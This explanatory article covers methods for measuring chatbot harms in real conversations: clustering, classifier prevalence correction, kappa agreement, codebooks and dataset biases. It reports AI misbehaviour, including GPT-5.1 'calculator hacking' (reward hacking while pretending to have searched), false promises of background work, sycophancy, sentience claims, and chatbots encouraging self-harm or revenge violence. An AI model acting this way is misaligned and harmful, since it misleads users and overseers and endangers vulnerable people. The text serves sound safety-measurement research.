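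Anthropic repeats the finding that about 3 percent of conversations do not match their cluster's description well, but says that it applies only to facets about a conversation's topic. The 2024 tests did not cover facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Researchers therefore cannot cite the published accuracy figures in support of the clusters that would interest them most, such as one called "Claude encouraged the user's false beliefs".

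A cluster's size can also understate how often a topic comes up, because each conversation gets only one description and counts towards only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If the woman had gone on to ask for help with her tax return, her conversation might have been counted only as tax advice.

The clusters also change from run to run, even on identical data, because the model words its answers differently each time. Suppose one run puts 600 conversations about stopping a medicine in a single cluster, and the next run moves 240 of them to a cluster about side effects. The subject would appear to have fallen by 40 percent, although the conversations were the same. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, and the merged cluster may combine unrelated activities.

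### Why Anthropic recommends classifiers for counting

Anthropic advises researchers to measure prevalence with categorical classifiers and to use open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains. A categorical classifier applies one question with a fixed set of answers to every conversation. "No" can be one of the answers, and a conversation on several topics can receive several labels. Cluster boundaries depend on all the conversations in the sample, whereas the classifier's question stays the same, so researchers can apply the same definition again a year later. Classifiers make mistakes, but researchers can estimate how many by comparing the labels with human judgments.

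Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a study of emotional conversations in which Anthropic had already divided the work this way. The researchers sampled about 4.5 million conversations and had Claude sort them into categories such as coaching, companionship and romantic role-play. To check the results, three people independently labelled 100 conversations. They agreed with Claude 84.3 percent of the time on the type of conversation and 89.8 percent on whether Claude had pushed back against the user. This check tested some labels for model behaviour, but as fixed questions, so its results don't carry over to open-ended clusters on the same subject.

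The researchers then used clusters to find what their categories had missed. In a separate sample of about 116,000 conversations, a model labeled the ones that mattered emotionally to the user, and 86 percent of the conversations it labeled this way fitted at least one category. To understand the other 14 percent, the researchers clustered the whole sample and looked at the clusters where the two sets of labels disagreed most. Many of these conversations were about medical information, the meaning of dreams, or poetry. The researchers had left these subjects out on purpose because they saw them as requests for information. If the clusters had revealed a type of emotional conversation that nobody had considered, the researchers could have added a category for it and counted those conversations.

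### The smallest pattern that can appear

The minimum cluster size puts a limit on what outside researchers can see. Anthropic does not state the minimum, so suppose that it is 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000:

smallest visible share = minimum cluster size ÷ sample size = 50 ÷ 250,000 = 0.02 percent

A pattern that makes up less than 0.02 percent of the sample cannot form its own cluster. Suppose one harm occurs in 0.076 percent of conversations and another in 0.018 percent, both rates that researchers have obtained with classifiers. The sample would contain about 190 cases of the first harm, enough to form a cluster, but only about 45 of the second, too few however serious they were. Another random sample would have about a one in four chance of containing 50 or more cases of the second harm, but all of them would have to land in the same cluster.

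Even the 190 cases could easily stay hidden. If the model mentions the harm in only a quarter of its answers, about 47 remain, which is too few. The cases could also be split among clusters. If Claude encourages people to stop taking a prescribed medicine, for example, a facet about the user's request might scatter the cases among clusters about sleep, weight gain, pregnancy and travel. And if most of the 190 conversations came from a handful of people, the cluster could fall below the separate minimum number of accounts.

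A larger sample lowers the limit. About 278,000 conversations would contain 50 cases of the rarer harm on average, though a researcher would want a much larger sample to be reasonably sure of seeing it. But the limit may well rise, because Anthropic plans to substantially increase the minimum number of users per cluster to protect privacy. If a cluster needed at least 200 users, and so at least 200 conversations, a sample of 250,000 could not show harms that occur in less than 0.08 percent of conversations, including both of these.

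Researchers can partly solve this problem by narrowing the sample first, as Anthropic did before the elections. Suppose that one conversation in twenty is about health, and that the rarer harm occurs only in those conversations. A sample of 250,000 health conversations would then contain about 900 cases, as many as 5 million conversations of all kinds. But the researchers would have to suspect in advance that the harm occurred in health conversations. The absence of a cluster is therefore weak evidence that a harm is absent, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that the system cannot prove that something isn't happening.

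### Searching for misbehaviour first, then counting it

Models can also look for something wrong in each conversation before any grouping. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything that might explain the change, and rated the severity from 0 (no problem) to 7. After that, models clustered the problems to find common themes.

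In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user then reported that all their data was gone. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. OpenAI had not told the judges which failures to expect. As a check, Sheahan compared the problems the judges found in three successive models, and the differences matched what users and OpenAI had already reported, such as GPT-5's cooler tone.

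Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. Worsening mood therefore helps in deciding where to look first, but it will miss anyone who leaves happy, including the woman with the antidepressant. It also sometimes finds harm by accident. In one likely romance scam, the user asked ChatGPT to rewrite pleas for money, and the judges caught the conversation only because they mistook those pleas for signs of the user's own distress.

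With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. It was the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in the models it studied, and the only new kind it identified in those models' traffic.

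*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. When it finds one, the researchers add it to the list and write fixed instructions for a grader, a model that decides whether a reply is an example. They use the grader's count to calculate how often the misbehaviour occurs. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic.

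Williams and colleagues report that this audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They ran the test after the release, when they already knew about the behaviour, and they call it limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

Clustering by the user's request would probably have missed calculator hacking. People ask for calculations while planning budgets, cooking or doing homework, so the cases would be spread across many clusters, and users had little reason to complain about a search that never happened. A facet about whether the assistant described its use of tools honestly might have worked, but only if someone had thought to include it. The behavior can also be too rare to form a cluster. With a later model, GPT-5.2, the grader found calculator hacking in 11 of every 100,000 replies. In a sample of 250,000 conversations with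 one reply from each, that is about 28 cases, too few for a cluster of 50.

An audit that examines replies one by one needs no minimum group size to protect privacy, so it can work with fewer cases. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI examined about 700,000 conversations and assumed, without showing it, that its audit would notice any new misbehaviour that occurred at least 10 times. A behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003 percent would occur 20 times on average in that sample, and would almost certainly occur at least 10 times. With a sample of 250,000, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.008 percent, compared with 0.02 percent for the clusters. OpenAI's sample left out business customers and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file, so the audit could have missed a new problem with uploaded documents.

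Searching this way can also miss harms. A judge that reads one conversation at a time would have passed every request in the keyword-spam operation, because none of them broke a rule. Only the similarity between accounts revealed the operation, and clustering is much better at finding that.

Once OpenAI had a fixed definition of calculator hacking, it could track the behaviour from one model to the next and check its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the researchers fixed that number before looking at the real results. The grader found 35.2 per 100,000 in real traffic, about 21 times as many. Assuming that the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level of 11 per 100,000 would have been more accurate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

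## Reading transcripts to define a harm and check labels

Researchers have to read conversations to define a harm, to check whether an automated label is right, and to see the order of events: who raised an idea, when the chatbot agreed, and what the user did next. For example, somebody had to define calculator hacking before OpenAI's grader could count cases of it. Flag counts and cluster summaries leave out the wording, so they aren't enough for any of these tasks.

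### Writing a definition that two readers apply alike

Suppose a researcher wants to study what happened to the woman who stopped taking her antidepressant. A first definition might be "The chatbot encourages the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine." The researcher and a colleague read the same 50 conversations separately, then compare their answers. They disagree about the woman. She had already stopped, so one reader thinks the chatbot encouraged nothing, while the other thinks that congratulating her was encouragement. It is also unclear whether the definition should cover a user whose doctor had told him to stop, or a user writing a novel in which a character throws away her pills.

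After discussing these cases, the readers write a longer version: "The user has stopped, or plans to stop, a prescribed medicine without the prescriber's agreement, and the chatbot approves without advising them to contact a doctor or pharmacist. Exclude fiction and other people's medicines." They add examples that count and near misses that don't, with reasons. Such a document is called a codebook, and each definition in it is a code. The readers try the new version on fresh conversations, because they would agree too easily about the 50 they just discussed. They revise and repeat until they agree well enough, and a third person settles the remaining disagreements.

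A researcher can borrow a published codebook, but its near misses, the examples a code excludes, matter as much as its definitions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) has a code for chatbot messages that encourage or help with self-harm. One near miss is a message telling a user that they are legally free to stop taking their medication unless a court has ordered it, which is excluded because stopping a medicine is not clearly harmful without more context. That is reasonable in a study of self-harm, but anyone who used the code to look for cases like the woman's would miss them.

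### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which two readers agree can be misleading when a harm is rare, because two people who answered "no" every time without reading anything would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each reader says yes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

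Suppose two readers code 100 conversations. Both say yes to 6 and both say no to 86. Each also says yes to 4 that the other rejects. They agree on 92 percent. Each reader says yes 10 percent of the time, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say no to 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82 percent:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

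If each reader had said yes half the time, chance agreement would be only 50 percent, and the same 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Researchers often call values between about 0.4 and 0.6 moderate and between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial, although these cut-offs are only conventions.

Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same codes in opposite orders. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied 185 written accounts of mental harm collected by the Human Line Project, a support group. Pairs of clinicians coded each account, and a third person settled disagreements. The pairs agreed 93.5 percent of the time on whether the user had harmed someone else, but kappa was only 0.27. On whether the user had delusions, they agreed 70.8 percent of the time, yet kappa was 0.52. Only five accounts described harm to someone else,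 so nearly all the agreement on that code was about its absence. With so few cases, one or two different answers would also change kappa a good deal.

Morrin and colleagues suggest that delusions were hard to judge because people wrote short accounts afterwards and often didn't say how firmly the person had held the belief. A transcript at least preserves what the user wrote at the time. But even with the full text, people can disagree about the answer to a vague question. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two people judged whether the user's task was complete by the end of a conversation, and they agreed on 62 percent of the sample, with a kappa of 0.25.

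### Checking what a label measures

GPT-4o-mini had labelled every conversation in that study by whether the user's task was completed. When people read WildChat conversations labelled incomplete, they found that in many of them the user had no real task and had typed, for example, only "Hi". The researchers therefore treat the label as a rough measure of how concrete the user's request was. This changes the meaning of their finding that frequent Bing Copilot users complete more tasks, because those users may just make more concrete requests.

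Researchers should also read conversations that a classifier did not flag. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's moderation tool on a million public conversations, and it flagged about 5 percent. They then read samples and found many potentially harmful conversations that the tool had missed, so they expect the true share to be higher. Correcting such a figure is part of counting a harm with classifier flags, and it requires a planned sample of sufficient size.

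### Nineteen users who reported delusional spirals

Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, used all these steps on the chat logs of people whose conversations had drawn them into delusions. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to answer a survey and upload their chat histories. They received other logs through the Human Line Project, with the users' consent, and journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The team excluded logs that were not in English, could not be read by its software, or showed no sign of delusion. The final sample was 19 users, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages, nearly half of them from two users. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o.

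Five researchers read samples of every log and three logs in full. With guidance from a psychiatrist on the team, they developed a list of 53 codes and cut it to 28 over three rounds of coding and revision. Some codes cover what users do, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or treating the chatbot as a person. Others cover what the chatbot does, such as claiming to be sentient or telling the user that their ideas have historic importance.

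The team could not code so many messages by hand, so a Gemini 3 model scored each message from 0 to 10 on every relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 or higher counted as a yes for most codes, but the threshold was 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others. To check the model, three people judged 20 messages for each code without seeing the model's answers. Half of these messages were ones the model had marked as a yes, and half were chosen at random. Agreement among the three people was 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.57.

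Agreement varied widely between codes, which these averages don't show. For the chatbot's claims of sentience, agreement between the model and the majority was 0.89. For the code about grand or historic significance, the model marked 13 of the 20 messages and the majority agreed with 4 of those, but the human readers hardly agreed with each other (0.17). The model applied that code to 37.5 percent of chatbot messages, which is probably much too high. The model marked too many messages in general. In the random half of the check, it marked 49 of 280. People confirmed 19 of those and found only 6 that it had missed.

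Two researchers read every message the model had marked as expressing a user's thoughts of suicide or violence. They kept 69 of 81 for suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 for violence. Their review removed the false alarms but could not recover cases the model had missed.

The conversations were full of flattery and claims of feeling. On average across users, 15.5 percent of user messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2 percent of chatbot messages claimed or implied sentience. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 percent. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in a third, although one passage of the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement.

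The figure of a third is also uncertain because the researchers had verified the users' violent messages by hand but not the chatbot's replies. In the 20-message check, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the model had marked as encouraging violence. The label may be more accurate on replies to violent messages, where real cases are more common. Researchers can judge a single case by reading it, without relying on the label. In one case, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and taking revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

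A rate also depends on whether each user or each message counts equally. Moore and colleagues average most rates over users, and 9.1 percent of chatbot messages expressed romantic interest by that method. Pooling all the chatbot's messages gives a little over 21 percent, because some users with very long logs received many romantic messages.

### Who said what first

One user in the study began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A count of delusional messages would include this user's later messages without showing how the delusion began. An automated label based on a message and the three before it can easily miss a role-play that started hundreds of messages earlier.

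Even a complete export leaves some doubt about the order of messages. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree and adds a branch when a user edits a message or asks for a new answer. To get a single sequence, Moore and colleagues followed the branch that the export marked as current, or the deepest one if none was marked. If a user had asked for a new answer after a sensible reply, that reply could be missing from the sequence.

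Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 users to study timing. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the odds of later ones. The effect then fades by a constant proportion with each turn:

remaining effect = initial effect × 0.5^(turns ÷ half-life)

A user's delusional message had a strong initial effect on the chatbot (5.68 in log-odds), with a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user started much smaller, at 1.25, but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. After three turns, the user's effect has fallen to about 0.06 and the chatbot's to 0.10. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the longest-lasting effect on it, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, and were the largest influence over whole conversations. Users tended to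 cause sudden jumps in delusional content, while the chatbot kept it going by staying consistent with what it had already written.

Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo their users, but a chatbot's message can predict a user's later message without causing it. Suppose a user has stopped sleeping and begins to ask strange questions. The chatbot answers with a delusional theory, and the user adopts it an hour later. The model would attribute some of that belief to the chatbot even if the user's illness would have produced a similar one anyway. The model also treats every label as correct, although human readers rejected about a quarter of the delusional labels on chatbot messages and a third of those on user messages.

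### What a sample chosen for harm can show

The 19 logs show that long delusional exchanges happen, and they give more detail about them than any complaint or count could. They are useful for writing definitions and building tests, such as one that checks whether a new model can recover after an earlier reply has endorsed a delusion.

The logs cannot show how common such exchanges are. Every user showed delusional thinking, but this is not a finding, because the researchers had excluded logs without it. The logs also cannot show which features of a conversation are dangerous. The chatbot claimed sentience or feelings in 18 of the 19 logs. Such claims would be a very good warning sign if 1 percent of ordinary heavy users received them, but useless if 95 percent did. Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users to compare, so their results fit both possibilities.

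People who are still deluded are less likely to volunteer, because they may not believe that anything is wrong. Morrin and colleagues found some evidence of this in the accounts they studied. Relatives, partners and friends reported loss of insight more often than affected people reported it about themselves, a gap of 38 percentage points. A donated sample therefore tends to contain people who have recovered enough to see the harm, and people whose families have their chat histories.

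### Who is missing from other collections

WildChat is much larger, and its users were not chosen for having been harmed. They get free access to ChatGPT models without an account, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they consent twice to the collection and public release of their conversations. Some users may come from poorer backgrounds or from countries where ChatGPT is banned, and others may want to test its limits with explicit or prohibited requests. Ai2, which created the collection, says the hosting site mostly attracts developers and people connected with the IT sector.

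*Adopt ≠ Adapt* provides the best measure of the difference. By about September 2024, 55 percent of WildChat conversations were requests to generate text, compared with 12 percent on Bing Copilot. Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's heaviest ones. Later WildChat records also contain many near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation, probably sent by scripts. The comparison with Copilot undermines the claim in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) that WildChat covers "the full range of how people actually use AI".

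A safety researcher can also download the wrong version of a dataset. According to the page for *WildChat 4.8M Full* (2025), the standard release leaves out toxic conversations, which are available only in a restricted-access version. Even that version omits about 61,000 conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as sexual content involving minors.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models. The conversations average two exchanges, so they are poorly suited to studying a belief that develops over weeks. Their topics also differ from those in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a distinct group of prompts for the image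 generator Midjourney in WildChat.

In both collections, users agree to the release before they start typing. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead used the Internet Archive to find conversations that people had already published through share links. They argue that this avoids observer bias, because users did not know during the chat that researchers would read it. But it introduces selection bias, because people choose which conversations to publish. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 percent of user messages in ShareChat and 6.05 percent in WildChat, as one would expect if people keep their more embarrassing conversations private.

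Providers hold the fullest records, but their researchers may have to exclude users who have refused permission. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, excluded users who had opted out of training. People who discuss a crime or a mental breakdown may well opt out more often than others. Leaving a training setting switched on is also weaker consent than donating a log to a named study.

| Source of transcripts | Size | Dates | Terms | Who is likely to be missing |
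|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | About 3.2 million conversations in the standard release; 4.7 million in the restricted full version | Spring 2023 to July 2025 | Two consents, in exchange for free access | Typical account holders; people who want privacy |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations from about 210,000 internet addresses | April to August 2023 | Acceptance of the site's terms of use | People who talk to one chatbot over a long period |
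| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations on five platforms | April 2023 to October 2025 | Users had published the links themselves | People with conversations they would not show others |
| Logs in Moore and colleagues | 19 users, 391,562 messages | Donated September 2025 to January 2026 | Consent to research | Unharmed users; people who do not recognise the harm |
| Bing Copilot logs in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | 11,905 users, 812,650 conversations | April to September 2024 | Microsoft's internal ethics and privacy review | Users of the interface in other languages; anyone active in the previous three months |

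### When a question tested on WildChat fails elsewhere

These differences caused problems in Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside research groups. The groups could not read Claude conversations, so they tested the wording of their facets on WildChat, where they could compare each answer with the text. Some facets that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic says this happened because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use.

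The antidepressant definition could fail in the same way. Suppose that on WildChat, most conversations about stopping a medicine are scenes from stories. The researchers add a rule excluding fiction, after which the model and two human readers agree almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.9. Claude's users might include nurses asking how to reduce a patient's dose, and patients whose doctors have already told them to stop. The definition excludes both groups, but the kappa doesn't show whether the model applies it correctly to them, because the WildChat test included hardly any such cases. Someone with permission has to read a sample of the conversations the study is about.

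Moore and colleagues' codes carry the same risk in reverse, and the researchers warn against using them to pick out delusional conversations. They developed the codes on logs in which the model labeled 42 percent of chatbot messages as having metaphysical themes, such as awakening or consciousness. In ordinary use, many messages with these themes would come from philosophy homework, meditation advice or fantasy novels.

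## Counting a harm with classifier flags

Once readers agree on a definition of the harm, a developer can have a classifier apply it to millions of conversations and count the flags. That count is not the harm's prevalence, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when a harm is rare.

Some classifiers also detect something broader than the harm a researcher wants to count. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai that detects conversations about suicide and self-harm and shows the user a banner with helplines. It flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. That is sensible for a banner, because showing one to a novelist does little harm. But the share of conversations it flags measures how often the subject comes up, not how often someone is at risk.

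### Correcting the flagged rate

A classifier flags some of the real cases and, by mistake, some of the harmless conversations:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A researcher who knows the flagged rate, the recall and the specificity can solve this for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

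Suppose that 700 of a million conversations contain a harm, a true rate of 0.07 percent, and that the classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. It flags 630 of the real cases and 999 of the 999,300 harmless conversations. In total it flags 0.163 percent, more than twice the true rate, and only 39 percent of its flags are right. The formula recovers the true rate:

(0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0007, or 0.07 percent

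If the specificity falls to 99.8 percent, perhaps because the developer reworded the classifier's instructions, the classifier flags about 1,999 harmless conversations as well as the same 630 harmful ones. Together these are 0.263 percent of all conversations. The flagged rate has risen by 61 percent, though the true rate has not changed. A researcher who still assumed a specificity of 99.9 percent would calculate a true rate of 0.18 percent.

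If the researcher assumes too low a specificity, such as 99.8 percent when it is really 99.9, the formula can give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. This is a reasonable convention, but a zero obtained this way is not evidence that the harm is absent.

Errors in recall do less damage. If the classifier caught 70 percent of real cases and the researcher assumed it caught 90 percent, the corrected rate would be 0.054 percent, too low by about a fifth. For this reason, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest concentrate on false alarms in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). They estimate every day what share of views go to content that breaks a given rule.

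Common problems are much easier to count. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1 percent of them, with a recall of 82.5 percent and a specificity of 94.2 percent. The corrected rate was almost the same, at 26.5 percent, because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

### How precisely the error rates must be known

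For a rare harm, researchers need many human judgments to estimate recall and specificity. Suppose people read 2,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier wrongly flagged two. That suggests a specificity of 99.9 percent, but it is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.36 percent. If the classifier flags 0.163 percent of all conversations and has a recall of 90 percent, the true rate of the harm could be anything from zero to 0.17 percent.

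A study should include this uncertainty in its final range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does so by simulation. Its researchers resampled their data 10,000 times, drew new plausible values for recall and specificity each time, applied the formula, and reported the range that contained the middle 95 percent of the results. The final range may not settle a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction to a difference between two versions of an AI system and got a range that included zero, so it could not show which version was worse.

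The formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, which approaches zero as the classifier approaches guessing, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. If a classifier flags nothing, no formula can correct the count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in an AI agent's transactions. On one set of conversations it reported no defects, so a reader of its dashboard would have concluded that the agent was working perfectly.

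The error rates must also apply to the same unit as the flags. *Catching One in Five* measured recall by kinds of defect, but the judge assessed each turn separately, so the paper's corrected figures are only rough illustrations. The error rates must come from the same sort of conversations as the flags too, because a question that works on one collection, such as WildChat, can fail on another.

### Reading samples of flagged and unflagged conversations

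A researcher can avoid most of these problems by not estimating specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports involving pregnant women, points out that when real cases occur at a rate near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports already flagged as hits, where real cases were far more common.

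Two-stage sampling uses the same idea. The classifier first divides the conversations into flagged and unflagged. People then read a random sample from each group and multiply the share of real cases they find by the size of the group:

total cases = flagged conversations × share real + unflagged conversations × share real

In the example with 99.9 percent specificity, the classifier flags 1,629 of a million conversations. Suppose people read 400 of those and judge 155 of them, or 38.75 percent, to be real. Applying that share to all 1,629 gives about 631 real cases, close to the true 630. This estimate doesn't require an assumed specificity, because people measure directly how many flags are wrong by reading them.

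The other 998,371 conversations, which the classifier didn't flag, take the most work to check because they contain only 70 missed cases, about one in 14,000. Reviewers who read 3,000 of them will probably find none, and might then count the missed cases as zero.

If a reader finds no real cases in n random conversations, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 percent confidence. This is called the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of all the conversations are real cases, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n.

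For 3,000 conversations, that limit is 0.1 percent, which is higher than the rate the researcher is looking for. It would allow almost 1,000 missed cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.16 percent. To lower the limit to 0.01 percent, or about 100 missed cases, people would have to read 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no cases. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, compared with about 13 hours for the 400 flagged ones.

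They might find some of the missed cases, since a sample of 30,000 would contain two on average. If they found two, their best estimate would be 67 missed cases, very close to the true number, but the upper limit would rise to about 210.

Researchers can spend fewer hours labeling if they sample likely violations more often. Dobi and colleagues give every item a known chance of selection, which rises with its number of views and its risk score from Pinterest's safety models. They then weight each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, so an item that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. For the same number of labels, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With conversations, a researcher could read more of those that scored just below the classifier's threshold. This helps a great deal if the missed cases are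 among them. But if the classifier gave the missed cases low scores, they remain among hundreds of thousands of low-scoring conversations, where the rule of three still applies.

A stronger model could also classify the 30,000 unflagged conversations. But if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce about 30 false positives along with the two real cases. People would then need about an hour to read those 32. This would still leave out any case that both models missed, and two models from the same company may well miss the same ones.

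### OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are probably the best-known rates of this kind. The company considered three kinds of warning sign:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit indicators) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators, including suicidal thoughts) |
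| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. OpenAI notes that some users show more than one sign, so adding the three numbers would count those people more than once. The company calls its percentages an initial analysis and warns that small differences in measurement can change them significantly.

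In its announcement, OpenAI did not report the recall or specificity of the detectors behind these estimates, or whether it corrected for their errors. If 0.07 percent were an uncorrected flagged rate and the detector had a recall of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.95 percent, the true rate would be about 0.025 percent, or 200,000 people. If the detector instead had no false positives and a recall of 50 percent, it would be 0.14 percent, or 1.1 million people.

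The announcement does include one measure of agreement. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. This bears on OpenAI's claims that its model had improved, but it does not test whether the users counted in the table were showing signs of mania.

The message rates are a weak check on the user rates. ChatGPT's users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. If one message in 10,000 were flagged at random, about 0.26 percent of users would be flagged each week. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is 0.07 percent, so if the message and user figures come from the same labels, the flagged messages must be concentrated in fewer people. This is evidence against random errors being the main source of the flags, but systematic errors could produce the same pattern, since a novelist writing a manic narrator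 would also send many flagged messages.

It is hard to say whether any of these signs had become more common by October 2025. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators originally looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for self-harm or distress.

Later announcements make comparison harder. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At an unchanged rate of 0.07 percent, that means 630,000 people, 70,000 more than Platformer's figure, even though each user is no more likely to be affected. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually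 from subtle cues. If OpenAI began counting cases in the same way, the rate would rise because the detector had improved. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Rates for teenagers can't extend the 2025 figures, which cover all users.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports rates for a much more common problem, sycophancy, in which Claude agrees too readily or praises too much. A classifier picked out about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A model then judged Claude sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. People checked only a small subset of the labels.

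Even at these rates, the errors could matter. If the classifier had a recall of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent in every subject, the corrected overall rate would be about 5 percent instead of 9, and the corrected rate for relationships would be about 27 percent instead of 25. The finding that Claude is more sycophantic about relationships would still hold, with a wider gap, but the original overall figure would be too high.

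### Severe cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues describe their classifiers in more detail than OpenAI does, so a reader can check their rates more closely. Their study of feedback ratings tracked change over time, but their main analysis used a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 percent. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three types of disempowerment potential and four related conditions, such as the user's vulnerability.

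The model flagged 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. For the other two types, The Decoder reports rates of one in 2,100 for moral judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, in which the user visibly adopted a false belief or took an action and regretted it. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018 percent.

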